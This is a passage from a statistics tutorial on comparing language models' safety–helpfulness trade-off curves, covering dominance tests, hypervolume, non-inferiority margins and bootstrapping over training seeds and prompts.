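The largest-gap test is sensitive to any kind of difference, but researchers who care about a particular kind can use a test aimed at it. Dominance ranking, which Zitzler and colleagues recommend as the first step in any comparison, tests whether one method's fronts are better than the other's more often than the reverse. Each front's rank is the number of the other method's fronts that are better than it, so 0 is the best possible rank. The test statistic is the difference between the two methods' rank sums. To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the runs as before and recompute the ranks. They can't use the standard tables for rank tests, because those assume that any two results can be put in order.

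K's third run has rank 1 because L's second run is better than it, and K's fifth run has rank 3 because three of L's runs are better than it. K's other three runs and all of L's runs have rank 0. The ranks sum to 4 for K and 0 for L. Of the 252 divisions, 60 have a difference of at least 4, so the p-value is 0.24.

The test needs no reference point, and its result does not depend on the units of either score, but it has low power when fronts cross. Of the 25 pairs with one front from K and one from L, 21 are incomparable and contribute nothing. Extreme settings also distort the ranks, because a front with a setting safer than any tested for the other method always has rank 0, however poor its other settings are. Both methods' sweeps should therefore cover the same range.

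### Tests on hypervolume

The most common approach reduces each run to its hypervolume and compares the two sets of numbers. The comparison can use a permutation test on the means or the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and compares the two methods' ranks. Zitzler and colleagues prefer both to tests that assume a normal distribution, an assumption that is hard to check with fewer than 100 runs. They note that rank tests are less sensitive to outliers but also less powerful than permutation tests.

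L's hypervolumes, measured from (0, 0), range from 6,900 to 7,200. All are above K's highest, 6,800, so either test gives the smallest possible p-value, 0.008. Hypervolume adds up small advantages over many goals, while the largest-gap test uses only the goal with the biggest difference.

The next table compares the tests on K and L, and on two more methods that produce front A and front C in all five runs.

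| Test | K against L | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest EAF gap | 0.52 | 0.008 |
| Dominance ranking | 0.24 | 1 |
| Mean hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.008, L ahead | 0.008, C ahead |
| Mean hypervolume from (50, 50) | 0.84, L ahead | 0.008, A ahead |

The largest-gap test detects a difference between A and C that dominance ranking misses because their fronts always cross. Hypervolume again ranks A and C in opposite orders under the two reference points, and for K and L, moving the reference point changes the p-value from the smallest possible to one of the largest. Reports of a hypervolume test should therefore state the reference point with the conclusion.

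Hypervolume also gives the size of a difference, which a rank or a p-value does not. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (Ambrosini, 2026) uses it to compare optimisers in design software, under a statistical plan fixed before the final runs. Four implementations of one genetic algorithm differed by up to 5% in hypervolume, a larger difference than that among three algorithms from different families. Using each optimiser's final set of designs instead of the best designs from the whole run understated some results by up to a third. A language-model comparison could go wrong in the same way if one method's front came from a full sweep and the other's from a few saved models.

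### Joint tests on several indicators

No single indicator captures everything about a front, so researchers often report several and test each one separately. Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov (2020), in *On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators*, propose testing them together. They treat each run as a point whose coordinates are its indicator values, then use the energy test to check whether points from different methods are farther apart on average than points from the same method.

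A joint test can reveal a difference that separate tests miss. Suppose two indicators rise and fall together from run to run, but one method always scores slightly higher on the second indicator for any value of the first. The methods' ranges may overlap almost completely on each indicator, yet plotting one indicator against the other shows two separate bands. Wang and colleagues found a case like this among four search algorithms with 20 runs each. On one problem with five objectives, the values of hypervolume and of a distance indicator overlapped heavily, but the joint test separated all four algorithms. The researchers inferred from the overlap that separate tests would have found no difference.

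The joint test doesn't show which method is better, so Wang and colleagues add a second step. They find the weighted average of the indicators, with no negative weights, that best separates the methods, and rank the methods by it. The weights varied widely from problem to problem. An algorithm chooses them to separate the data, and they need not match a deployer's priorities, so the ranking is harder to interpret than the test. Wang and colleagues left a study of the test's power to future work, and the limit on p-values from few runs applies here too.

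### Several methods or several tests

If no real differences exist, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Comparing three methods in pairs takes three tests, so a p-value must be at most 0.017 to count as significant, which requires at least five runs per method. Comparing five methods takes ten tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.005 and requires at least six runs per method.

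Zitzler and colleagues consider this correction too conservative in most cases and prefer resampling. For a single indicator such as hypervolume, the Kruskal–Wallis test compares all the methods at once. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca listed comparisons of more than two methods as an unsolved problem for attainment functions.

The same arithmetic applies to running several tests on the same two methods. If someone ran all four tests on K and L but reported only the hypervolume result from (0, 0), readers would see the p-value of 0.008 but not the other three, which were 0.24, 0.52 and 0.84.

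## From a difference to a claim of superiority

The largest-gap test can show that two methods differ at some goal, but not that either is better at every goal. Researchers who want to call a method superior need to define "superior" and test that claim directly.

### Three claims

"Method M is superior to method N" could mean several things. The attainment claim is that M attains every goal at least as often as N, and some goals more often. The head-to-head claim is that a random run of M usually produces a better front than a random run of N. The hypervolume claim is that M has a higher mean hypervolume than N.

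The attainment claim implies that M's mean hypervolume is at least as high as N's for every reference point. No other implication holds among the three claims. In these invented examples, every run produces a single operating point.

| Runs of M | Runs of N | M attains every goal at least as often | M's run better / N's run better | Mean hypervolume from (0, 0), M / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 60) or (60, 90), equally often | (89, 59) or (59, 89), equally often | yes | 50% / 0% | 5,400 / 5,251 |
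| (90, 90) in 25%, (60, 60) in 75% | (90, 60) in 25%, (60, 90) in 25%, (60, 60) in 50% | yes | 25% / 37.5% | 4,725 / 4,500 |
| (80, 80) in 60%, (40, 40) in 40% | (70, 70) always | no | 60% / 40% | 4,480 / 4,900 |

In the top row, each of N's results is one percentage point below one of M's on both scores, so M is level or ahead at every goal. But if we pair independent runs of M and N, M's model is better on both scores in only half of the pairs. In the other half, one model is cautious and the other is permissive, so neither is better on both. If each method had ten equally likely and widely spaced results instead of two, M's model would be better in only a tenth of the pairs.

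The middle row is worse for M. A quarter of M's runs attain (90, 90), which N never attains, and the two methods are equally likely to meet any goal that (60, 60), (90, 60) or (60, 90) meets. But three-quarters of M's runs end at (60, 60), and half of N's runs are better than that. A team that trained once with each method would therefore be more likely to see N ahead than M.

In the bottom row, M wins most of the pairs but has a lower mean hypervolume than N. Two-fifths of M's runs also fail to reach (70, 70), which N always reaches.

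A developer who will train once and has a particular goal cares about the probability of attaining it. Only the attainment claim covers every such developer. For two models that already exist, the corresponding claim is that one model's front dominates the other's.

### Testing against "not ahead everywhere"

Economists have a similar problem when they compare income distributions. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, wherever the poverty line is drawn, the share of people below it is no higher in the first than in the second. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that most tests take dominance as the null hypothesis. Such a test can reject dominance but can't establish it, because a small or noisy sample may fail to reject dominance even when it is false. They make nondominance the null hypothesis instead, so that rejecting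 it leaves only dominance.

With just two poverty lines, dominance requires a lead at both. Researchers can reject dominance if either lead is clearly negative, and can reject nondominance if both are clearly positive. If one lead is clearly positive and the other is close to zero, they can reject neither and should report that they can't tell whether there is dominance.

For trade-off curves, the null hypothesis is that the new method is not ahead in at least one comparison. The natural test statistic is the smallest lead, measured in standard errors. Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed this statistic in 1994. Davidson and Duclos also use it, and note that its result doesn't depend on the units of income.

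Using the smallest lead is the same as testing every comparison separately and claiming dominance only if all the tests pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level, however many tests there are. If the claim of dominance is false, the new method is not ahead in at least one comparison. The test for that comparison passes at most 5% of the time, so all the tests pass together at most 5% of the time, whether or not they are independent.

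A claim that the new method is ahead *somewhere* needs a correction for multiple testing, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The correction is unnecessary for a claim that the method is ahead *everywhere*, since that claim must pass every test and extra tests only make it harder to establish.

The actual rate of false claims is often far below 5%. If two methods were exactly equal in six independent comparisons, all six tests would pass about once in 64 million experiments. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, discuss this low error rate in a test of whether two drug products are equivalent. Berger argues that the test's error rate reaches 5% in the worst case, although it can fall towards zero as the data get noisier. He also argues that more powerful tests exist with the same worst-case error rate.

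Relaxing the level of each test to compensate can greatly increase the risk of a false claim. With six independent tests, a level of 61% each would raise the rate of false claims to about 5% if the methods were equal in all six comparisons. But if the new method were far ahead in five comparisons and equal in the sixth, the rate would be 61%. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rejects even milder suggestions, such as testing at 6% or 7% when a drug must succeed on two measures, because each measure is critical to the claim.

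### Six tests on two models

Fronts A and B from the running example can serve as measurements of two trained models. Matching their settings in order gives three pairs.

| Setting of A | Setting of B | Lead in safety | Lead in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 60) | (85, 55) | 5 | 5 |
| (80, 75) | (75, 70) | 5 | 5 |
| (60, 85) | (55, 80) | 5 | 5 |

If all six leads are real, A strictly dominates B. Six tests are therefore enough to cover the infinitely many goals that B attains.

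Both models answer the same prompts, so we can calculate a paired standard error for each lead from the prompt-by-prompt differences. Suppose that, of 400 harmful prompts, 43 get a safe answer only from A's model and 23 only from B's. A's lead is 20/400, or 5 percentage points, with a paired standard error of about 2 points.

Dividing the lead by its standard error gives *z* = 5/2 = 2.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires *z* above 1.645, so this comparison passes. If all six standard errors are 2, all six comparisons pass and the researchers can claim dominance. But if one standard error is 3.2, that comparison has *z* = 5/3.2 = 1.56 and fails, so they cannot claim dominance. Drug regulators use a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which requires *z* above 1.96.

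Passing all six tests takes more data than passing one. If A's true lead is 5 points and the standard error is 2, a single test has 80% power, so it passes in 80% of repeated experiments. Six independent tests would all pass in only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of experiments, even though A dominates B. For an 80% chance of passing all six, each test needs about 96% power. This requires cutting the standard error from 2 to about 1.45, which takes almost twice as many prompts. The loss of power is smaller when the tests tend to pass and fail together, as tests that reuse the same prompts may do.

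Drug trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the FDA's example, a migraine drug might have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Two independent tests with 80% power both pass only 64% of the time, so the FDA recommends about 90% power for each. It also advises against requiring more than two such measures unless they are clinically very important. A sweep of eleven settings, with two measures at each, would require 22.

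Testing fewer settings makes the claim easier to support but also narrower. If the researchers leave out B's safest setting, they cannot say that A dominates B's whole front.

The test on six leads compares only two trained models, and another training seed might reverse the result. To compare methods, researchers can choose a set of goals and test, at each goal, whether more runs of one method attain it. With five runs per method, a one-sided test at a single goal passes only if the new method attains the goal in at least four more runs than the old one. Method K would fail this test even at its best goal, (70, 70), which four of its runs and one of method L's attain, because the p-value is 0.10.

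### Choosing the matches in advance

A point of B needs only one point of A above it, no matter which. If researchers test all three points of A and keep whichever passes, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk for that point of B can be as high as 15%. Dropping a pair of settings because A did badly there similarly raises the risk of a false alarm.

The simplest protection is to fix the matches before scoring the models, for example by pairing settings that gave similar safety scores in a pilot. Another is to choose the matches on one set of prompts and test them on a fresh set. Researchers who want to test three candidate matches can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each at the 1.7% significance level. Choosing settings by their noisy scores can also inflate those scores.

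### The edges of the range

A test of this kind fails if it covers the whole range of goals, however much data researchers collect. The attainment functions are equal at goals that are trivially easy or impossible, so the difference there can't be significantly above zero.

Davidson and Duclos prove the corresponding result for incomes. Nobody in either population earns less than the lowest income, so the two shares are equal there. Just above it, the samples contain too few people to show a difference. If the poorest person in the data belongs to a sample of 400, the lead at that person's income is 1/400 and its standard error is almost exactly 1/400. Their ratio is about 1, far below 1.645, and it stays near 1 in a larger sample because the lead and the standard error shrink together.

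Fronts have the same problem at their ends. If both sweeps include a setting that refuses everything, both fronts contain the point (100, 0), and neither model can be better there. Two models that both handle 99.9% of harmful prompts safely will also be hard to distinguish on safety, even if one is far more helpful.

One remedy is to limit the claim to a region stated in advance. Davidson and Duclos justify this for poverty comparisons by noting that exact incomes below some minimum standard of living may not matter. Similarly, a deployer might care only about settings with safety scores between 75 and 95. Researchers can then leave out the system that refuses everything without weakening any claim the deployer would use.

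The researchers can also use the data to choose the region, if they fix one end of it and the order of testing beforehand. They might start with the most permissive pair of settings, move towards the cautious end, and stop at the first failure. Suppose A's leads over B have *z* = 2.5 at the two more permissive pairs, but one lead has only *z* = 1.56 at the most cautious pair, so that pair fails. The researchers can claim that A dominates B's two more permissive settings. The risk of claiming too much is still at most 5%, because the claim can extend too far only if the first pair where A is not really ahead passes by mistake.

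Davidson and Duclos compare the end of such a region to the end of a confidence interval. Where the region ends depends on the amount of data as well as the methods. More prompts would tend to extend it, so its end isn't necessarily the point where the new model's advantage stops.

### Non-inferiority margins

Another remedy is to accept a small loss in some comparisons. A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin Δ that the researchers set in advance. The new model passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead is above −Δ. Passing doesn't show that the new model is at least as good. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) warns that the term "non-inferiority" is misleading if taken literally, since only a superiority trial can show that.

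Suppose a new model and an old one score equally on a safety test, and the standard error of the difference is 0.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.98 to 0.98 points. The new model therefore fails a superiority test on safety but just passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. If it also passes a superiority test on helpfulness, the researchers can claim that it is more helpful and that its safety is lower by less than 1 point, if at all. This claim requires the new model to pass both the non-inferiority test on safety and the superiority test on helpfulness, so neither test needs a correction for multiple testing.

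Applying a margin to all six leads of A over B gives a weaker form of dominance. If every lower limit is above −2, adding 2 points to all of A's scores would make A weakly dominate B, which means the epsilon indicator *I*(A, B) is at most 2. The comparison that failed with a standard error of 3.2 would pass with this margin, since (5 + 2)/3.2 = 2.19. Passing alone doesn't show that A is ahead anywhere, because two identical models could pass with enough data.

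The choice of margin can decide the result, so regulators restrict it. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft to replace the older guideline, says the margin should reflect the largest clinically acceptable loss. Under the draft, researchers shouldn't choose a margin because it is the smallest their trial can achieve, or widen it because they expect the treatment to have other advantages. They should plan to demonstrate those advantages separately and weigh them against any loss afterwards.

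Both rules make sense for language models. The promise of more helpfulness doesn't justify a wider safety margin, and a team with only 100 harmful prompts may have to admit that it can't rule out a serious loss of safety. A margin in percentage points can also look smaller than it is. A drop in safety from 99% to 98% is a loss of one point, but it doubles the number of harmful prompts the model mishandles. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, small losses can add up even though every model passes. Comparing all of them with the same older model would reveal the decline.

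The EMA draft also warns about poor measurement. An insensitive measure makes a real advantage harder to detect in a superiority test, but in a non-inferiority test it makes a worse treatment look similar to a better one, so a false claim of non-inferiority becomes more likely. For example, if harmful prompts are so easy that every model refuses them, almost any model will look non-inferior on safety. Before relying on such a result, researchers should check that their prompts can distinguish a model known to be safe from one known to be unsafe.

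### Stochastic-dominance tests for language models

Several papers apply stochastic dominance to machine-learning benchmarks, but they compare distributions of scores instead of fronts. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) merges several metrics into one score for each answer and compares two models' scores over many prompts. One model has first-order dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every percentile. Second-order dominance compares the average score of the worst 1% of answers, the worst 2%, and so on up to all of them, so it suits users who want to avoid bad answers. In a comparison using eight metrics, Flan-T5 ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which doesn't reflect how badly a model fails.

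Showing dominance at every percentile is difficult with a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues relax the requirement. They calculate a violation ratio, which for first-order dominance is

(squared shortfalls, averaged over percentiles) / (squared differences, averaged over percentiles).

The ratio is 0 if the model dominates its rival and 1 if the rival dominates it. The model "almost" dominates if the ratio is below a chosen threshold of at most 0.5.

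For safety, the relaxation can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a new model scores 6 points lower than its rival in the bottom 10% of percentiles and 4 points higher in the rest. Its violation ratio is (0.1 × 36)/(0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 16) = 0.2, so it passes at a threshold of 0.25 even though its worst answers score lower than its rival's. The second-order ratio is only 0.013, because the gains at higher percentiles soon outweigh the early losses in the running total. The model would still fail exact second-order dominance, because its worst 10% of answers average 6 points lower.

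Nitsure and colleagues rank many models without a threshold by averaging each model's violation ratio against all the others. The order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose model 1 is 10 points ahead of model 2 at half of the percentiles and 9 points behind at the other half. Model 1 ranks first because its ratio is lower, 0.45 against 0.55. Adding a third model that is 1 point worse than model 2 at every percentile changes the averages to 0.40 for model 1 and 0.28 for model 2, so model 2 moves ahead.

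Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) object to rankings based on aggregates partly because of such reversals. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, they compare classifiers over a sample of data sets, with several quality scores for each. One classifier dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that respects the order of the scores and, where these are meaningful, the sizes of the differences between them. Two classifiers may be incomparable. A permutation test accounts for the choice of data sets, so the conclusion applies to further data sets of the same kind.

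Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, keep the metrics separate. One model dominates another if the answers in their two distributions can be paired so that the first model's answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The test again allows a limited amount of violation, and its null hypothesis is that the first model does not almost dominate the second. Its ranking of 12 language models on nine metrics was closer to ChatGPT's judgments than the rankings from two methods that merged the metrics first.

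None of these tests can compare trade-off curves without modification. Each evaluates a model at one setting, whereas a curve covers several settings, with scores already averaged over prompts. Researchers could run a test at each matched pair of settings and require every test to pass. But if answers are graded only as safe or unsafe, the percentage of safe answers determines the whole distribution, so a first-order dominance test adds nothing to a comparison of percentages. The test is more useful when a judge grades answers on a scale. Rioux and colleagues' version also requires a score on every metric for every answer, while many benchmarks measure safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on benign ones.

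Their definition also applies to training methods if we replace answers with runs. In the top row of the table of methods M and N, we can pair each (90, 60) run with an (89, 59) run, and each (60, 90) run with a (59, 89) run, so M dominates. In the middle row, no such pairing exists, because half of N's runs are better than (60, 60) and only a quarter of M's runs can match them. Dominance in this sense is therefore a stronger claim than the attainment claim, which M satisfies in both rows. Testing for dominance with this method would take many training runs, because its significance calculation relies on a large-sample approximation.

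## Noise from training seeds, prompts and sampled answers

The right standard error for a lead depends on whether the claim is about two trained models or the methods used to train them. A claim that one method makes safer models than another covers every model the methods might produce, including those nobody has trained yet. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call the trained model the artifact and the training method the procedure, and warn that most published results rest on a small number of artifacts.

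### What counts as a repetition

To compare two models, researchers hold both fixed and ask how the scores would change with other prompts. Each prompt is then an independent repetition, so 400 prompts give 400 repetitions. To compare two training methods, they ask how the scores would change if they trained the models again. Each training run then counts as one repetition, so a method used to train one model has only one, however many prompts that model answered.

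Suppose two methods are equally safe, with a mean safety score of 90, but the seed moves a run's true score by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A team trains one model with each method, tests each model on a separate set of 400 prompts, and applies the ordinary formula for the standard error of a percentage. The team will find a significant difference in about 38% of such experiments, and in about 76% if it uses 4,000 prompts per model. The test is working properly, since the two models usually do differ, but the team would be wrong to attribute the difference to the methods. Using more prompts makes this mistake more common because it measures the difference caused by the seeds more precisely.

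### Adding up the variances

Suppose a method has *R* runs, every run answers the same *n* prompts, and each run gives *K* answers per prompt. The variance of the method's average score is

σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(prompt)/*n* + σ²(run × prompt)/(*Rn*) + σ²(answer)/(*RnK*).

The run term reflects how much the runs' true scores differ, and the prompt term reflects how much prompts differ in difficulty. The run × prompt term reflects that some runs handle certain prompts better than other runs do. The answer term reflects random variation between answers that the same run gives to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the run term.

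For example, suppose three runs have a standard deviation of 3 points between them, and the prompts contribute a standard error of 2 points. If the two smaller terms are negligible, the variance is 9/3 + 4 = 7 and the standard error is √7 ≈ 2.65 points. Using four times as many prompts would halve their standard error to 1 point.

| Runs | Prompts | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | original number | 3 + 4 | 2.65 |
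| 3 | 4 times as many | 3 + 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | unlimited | 3 + 0 | 1.73 |
| 6 | original number | 1.5 + 4 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4 times as many | 1.5 + 1 | 1.58 |
| unlimited | original number | 0 + 4 | 2.00 |

With three runs, adding prompts cannot bring the standard error below 1.73. Adding runs also reduces the error only to a certain point, because all runs answer the same prompts. Adding prompts first and then runs takes the least compute here, since new prompts require no training.

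When two methods are compared, run noise from both affects the difference. Suppose each method has three separately seeded runs, with an observed standard deviation of 3 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(3²/3 + 3²/3) = 2.45 points. The usual threshold of two standard errors is too low here, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. In a standard t-test, a lead must be about 6.8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

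Some papers make the opposite mistake and report only the spread between runs. When all the runs use the same prompts, an unusually hard set of prompts lowers every score and leaves the spread unchanged. In the example, the standard error computed from that spread would be 1.73, but the correct value is 2.65.

### Prompts, answers and pairing

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured prompt noise and answer noise separately, using question-by-question results for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of a score on a random question is the variance of the questions' average scores (prompt noise) plus the average variance between answers to the same question (answer noise). Researchers can reduce prompt noise by pairing, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question before averaging. They can reduce answer noise by averaging several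 answers to each question.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
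| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Once the questions were paired, answer noise usually exceeded question noise, so averaging helped a lot. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting model, question noise was about a sixth of answer noise. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for refusals.

Pairing helps to the extent that two models fail on the same prompts, because shared failures increase the covariance term in the variance of the difference, Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). In the earlier comparison of fronts A and B, 43 of 400 harmful prompts got a safe answer only from A's model and 23 only from B's. The standard error of A's 5-point lead was 2.0 points, and an unpaired analysis would have raised it to 2.3. If the models had failed on more of the same prompts, so that the counts were 25 and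 5, the lead would still be 5 points but its standard error would fall to 1.35.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often safety verdicts change between answers to the same prompt. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. The seeds affect only the wording of a finished model's replies, and no model was retrained. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

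At temperature 0, the label changed across the five seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. A model at temperature 0 should always choose the most likely word, but rounding in parallel computation can still change the text. Some of the label changes were judge errors.

Such rates have a modest effect on a model's overall score. The highest rate, 23.6%, amounts to 207 of the 876 prompts. If the verdict on each of these 207 were a fair coin toss between safe and unsafe, the number of safe answers would have a standard deviation of about 7, or 0.8% of all prompts. The changes matter more for claims about individual prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

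Extra answers to the same prompt usually reduce the standard error less than answers to new prompts would. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 400 harmful prompts and gets a safety score of 90. The ordinary formula with *n* = 4,000 gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But if all ten answers to each prompt get the same verdict, the correct standard error is 1.5 points, the same as with one answer per prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages.

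Related prompts cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage. A safety benchmark of 100 requests, each phrased four ways, may likewise provide little more information than 100 prompts.

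Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn noise that would disappear by averaging several answers per prompt into variation between prompts, which remains. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to 0 triples this remaining variance.

### How much training seeds matter

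In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They tested each model after each of five passes through the data, using 440 harmful prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds, equivalent to safety scores of 27 and 18.

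All five models answered the same prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain the 9-point range, though sampling answers at temperature 0.7 widens such ranges. The 9-point range was also the widest among 40 combinations, and typical ranges were narrower. Still, a team that trained one model with each of two equivalent methods could have mistaken a gap of this size for progress. Fraser and colleagues note that their Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that researchers with one model per dataset might have concluded otherwise.

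Scores from different training seeds do not always follow a bell curve. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, a larger gap than any change to the data or training recipe produced. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. If one run in three scores this low, a team that trains three times has about a 30% chance of never seeing a low-scoring run.

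Large effects take fewer seeds to detect. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and compares this method with a rival using three seeds for each. The method's main safety advantages over the rival were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds. On compliance with benign requests and on instruction following, the paper treats any ordering of the two methods as noise. It therefore claims only what three seeds can support, that its safety training did not reduce either score.

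Which seed to vary depends on the claim being tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models that another project had pretrained three times on each of 25 data mixtures, and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds. Across the resulting 150 models, the data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. Repeating only the safety training would have missed more than half of the variance between runs on the same data, although the confidence intervals on these shares are wide.

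That omission does not matter if the claim is only that a method improves one particular pretrained model. If the claim is about pretrained models in general, each pretrained model counts as one repetition, and safety-training runs that start from the same model with different seeds are not independent. Sellam and colleagues first average over these seeds.

Pairing prompts cancels more of the prompt noise when both methods start from the same pretrained model. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98 after correction for answer noise. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

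Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead sample several sets of answers from one trained model. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safe and helpful, did this with five answers to each of 50 prompts. Harmlessness barely changed across the five sets, while win rates varied by a few points. The paper rightly says that this does not replace retraining with several seeds, since it measures the answer term of the variance but not the run term.

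### Errors that move a whole front

All the points on a front are measured on the same prompts. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually difficult harmful prompts, the safety score falls at every setting and the whole front shifts. Separate error bars on each point do not show this, because they look the same whether the errors are shared or independent.

Suppose front A comes from moving one model's refusal threshold and testing each setting on the same 400 harmful prompts. Its safety scores of 90, 80 and 60 have standard errors of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4. Every prompt handled safely at a permissive setting is also handled safely at a more cautious one, so the errors are positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.67 between those for the scores of 90 and 80.

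| Quantity | Standard error if errors were independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the scores of 90 and 80 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three safety scores | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Separate error bars therefore overstate the uncertainty in the front's shape and understate the uncertainty in its overall level. Because hypervolume depends heavily on the overall level, treating the points as independent will usually understate hypervolume's standard error.

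Training seeds can also move the points together. When one adjustable model produces the whole sweep, a seed that makes it unusually cautious tends to raise safety and lower helpfulness at every setting. This moves the points along the trade-off curve, so the errors in safety and helpfulness have opposite signs. Horizontal and vertical error bars would suggest that a run is just as likely to score too high on both. When researchers train a separate model for each setting, each point has its own seed noise, but the points still share the prompts.

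### Resampling runs and prompts together

A bootstrap can preserve all these connections if it resamples whole units and rebuilds the fronts each time:

1. Draw runs with replacement from each method, keeping all the settings of a run together. If runs of the two methods are paired by starting model, draw pairs.
2. Draw harmful prompts with replacement, and do the same separately for benign prompts. Keep paraphrases and translations of a request together.
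3. Use the same draw of prompts for every run, setting and method, with all the answers that belong to each prompt.
4. Recompute the two scores at every setting, find each run's front again, and recompute the comparison, such as the difference in mean hypervolume or in EAF at a chosen goal.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

For a claim about two particular models, skip step 1. Each repetition then contains the same two models with a new draw of prompts.

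Sellam and colleagues developed this method, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap, for single scores. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, and tested two ways to weaken its association of occupations with gender. Both used text with male and female pronouns swapped at random. The first continued training each existing copy on this text, and the second trained 25 new copies on it from scratch. Training from scratch appeared to lower the measured bias from 0.256 to 0.192 on a test covering 60 occupations.

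| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Someone who looked only at the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. Checking seeds and prompts separately would not have been enough either, because each check ignores the noise that the other measures. *SafeEvo* (2026) does more than most safety papers: it trains with four seeds per condition and runs a paired bootstrap over 159 prompts. However, its reported intervals reflect only the variation across prompts, not the combined noise from prompts and seeds.

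Pairing runs made a large difference in another of Sellam and colleagues' comparisons. Bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 in the original copies and from 0.0 to 0.4 after continued training. The ranges overlap, but bias fell in most copies, and the paired bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001.

The method is only approximate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for a table in which every row meets every column, such as one where every run answers every prompt. Resampling rows and columns separately slightly overstates the variance in large tables, and *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this approach stays reasonable when the table is uneven. Understating the variance is a more serious problem when there are few runs. With *R* runs, the bootstrap captures on average only (*R* − 1)/*R* of the variance due to runs, which is two-thirds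 for three runs. In the earlier example, it would give a variance of 2 + 4 instead of 3 + 4, and a standard error of 2.45 instead of 2.65. Three runs also allow only ten different selections of runs, so the tails of the bootstrap distribution are unreliable.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied a similar bootstrap to whole fronts of accuracy against the amount of reasoning a model does before answering. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew the same questions for all six models, redrew recorded reasoning attempts for each question, and recomputed the best possible fronts. They kept the six models fixed, so the bootstrap does not measure the effect of retraining.

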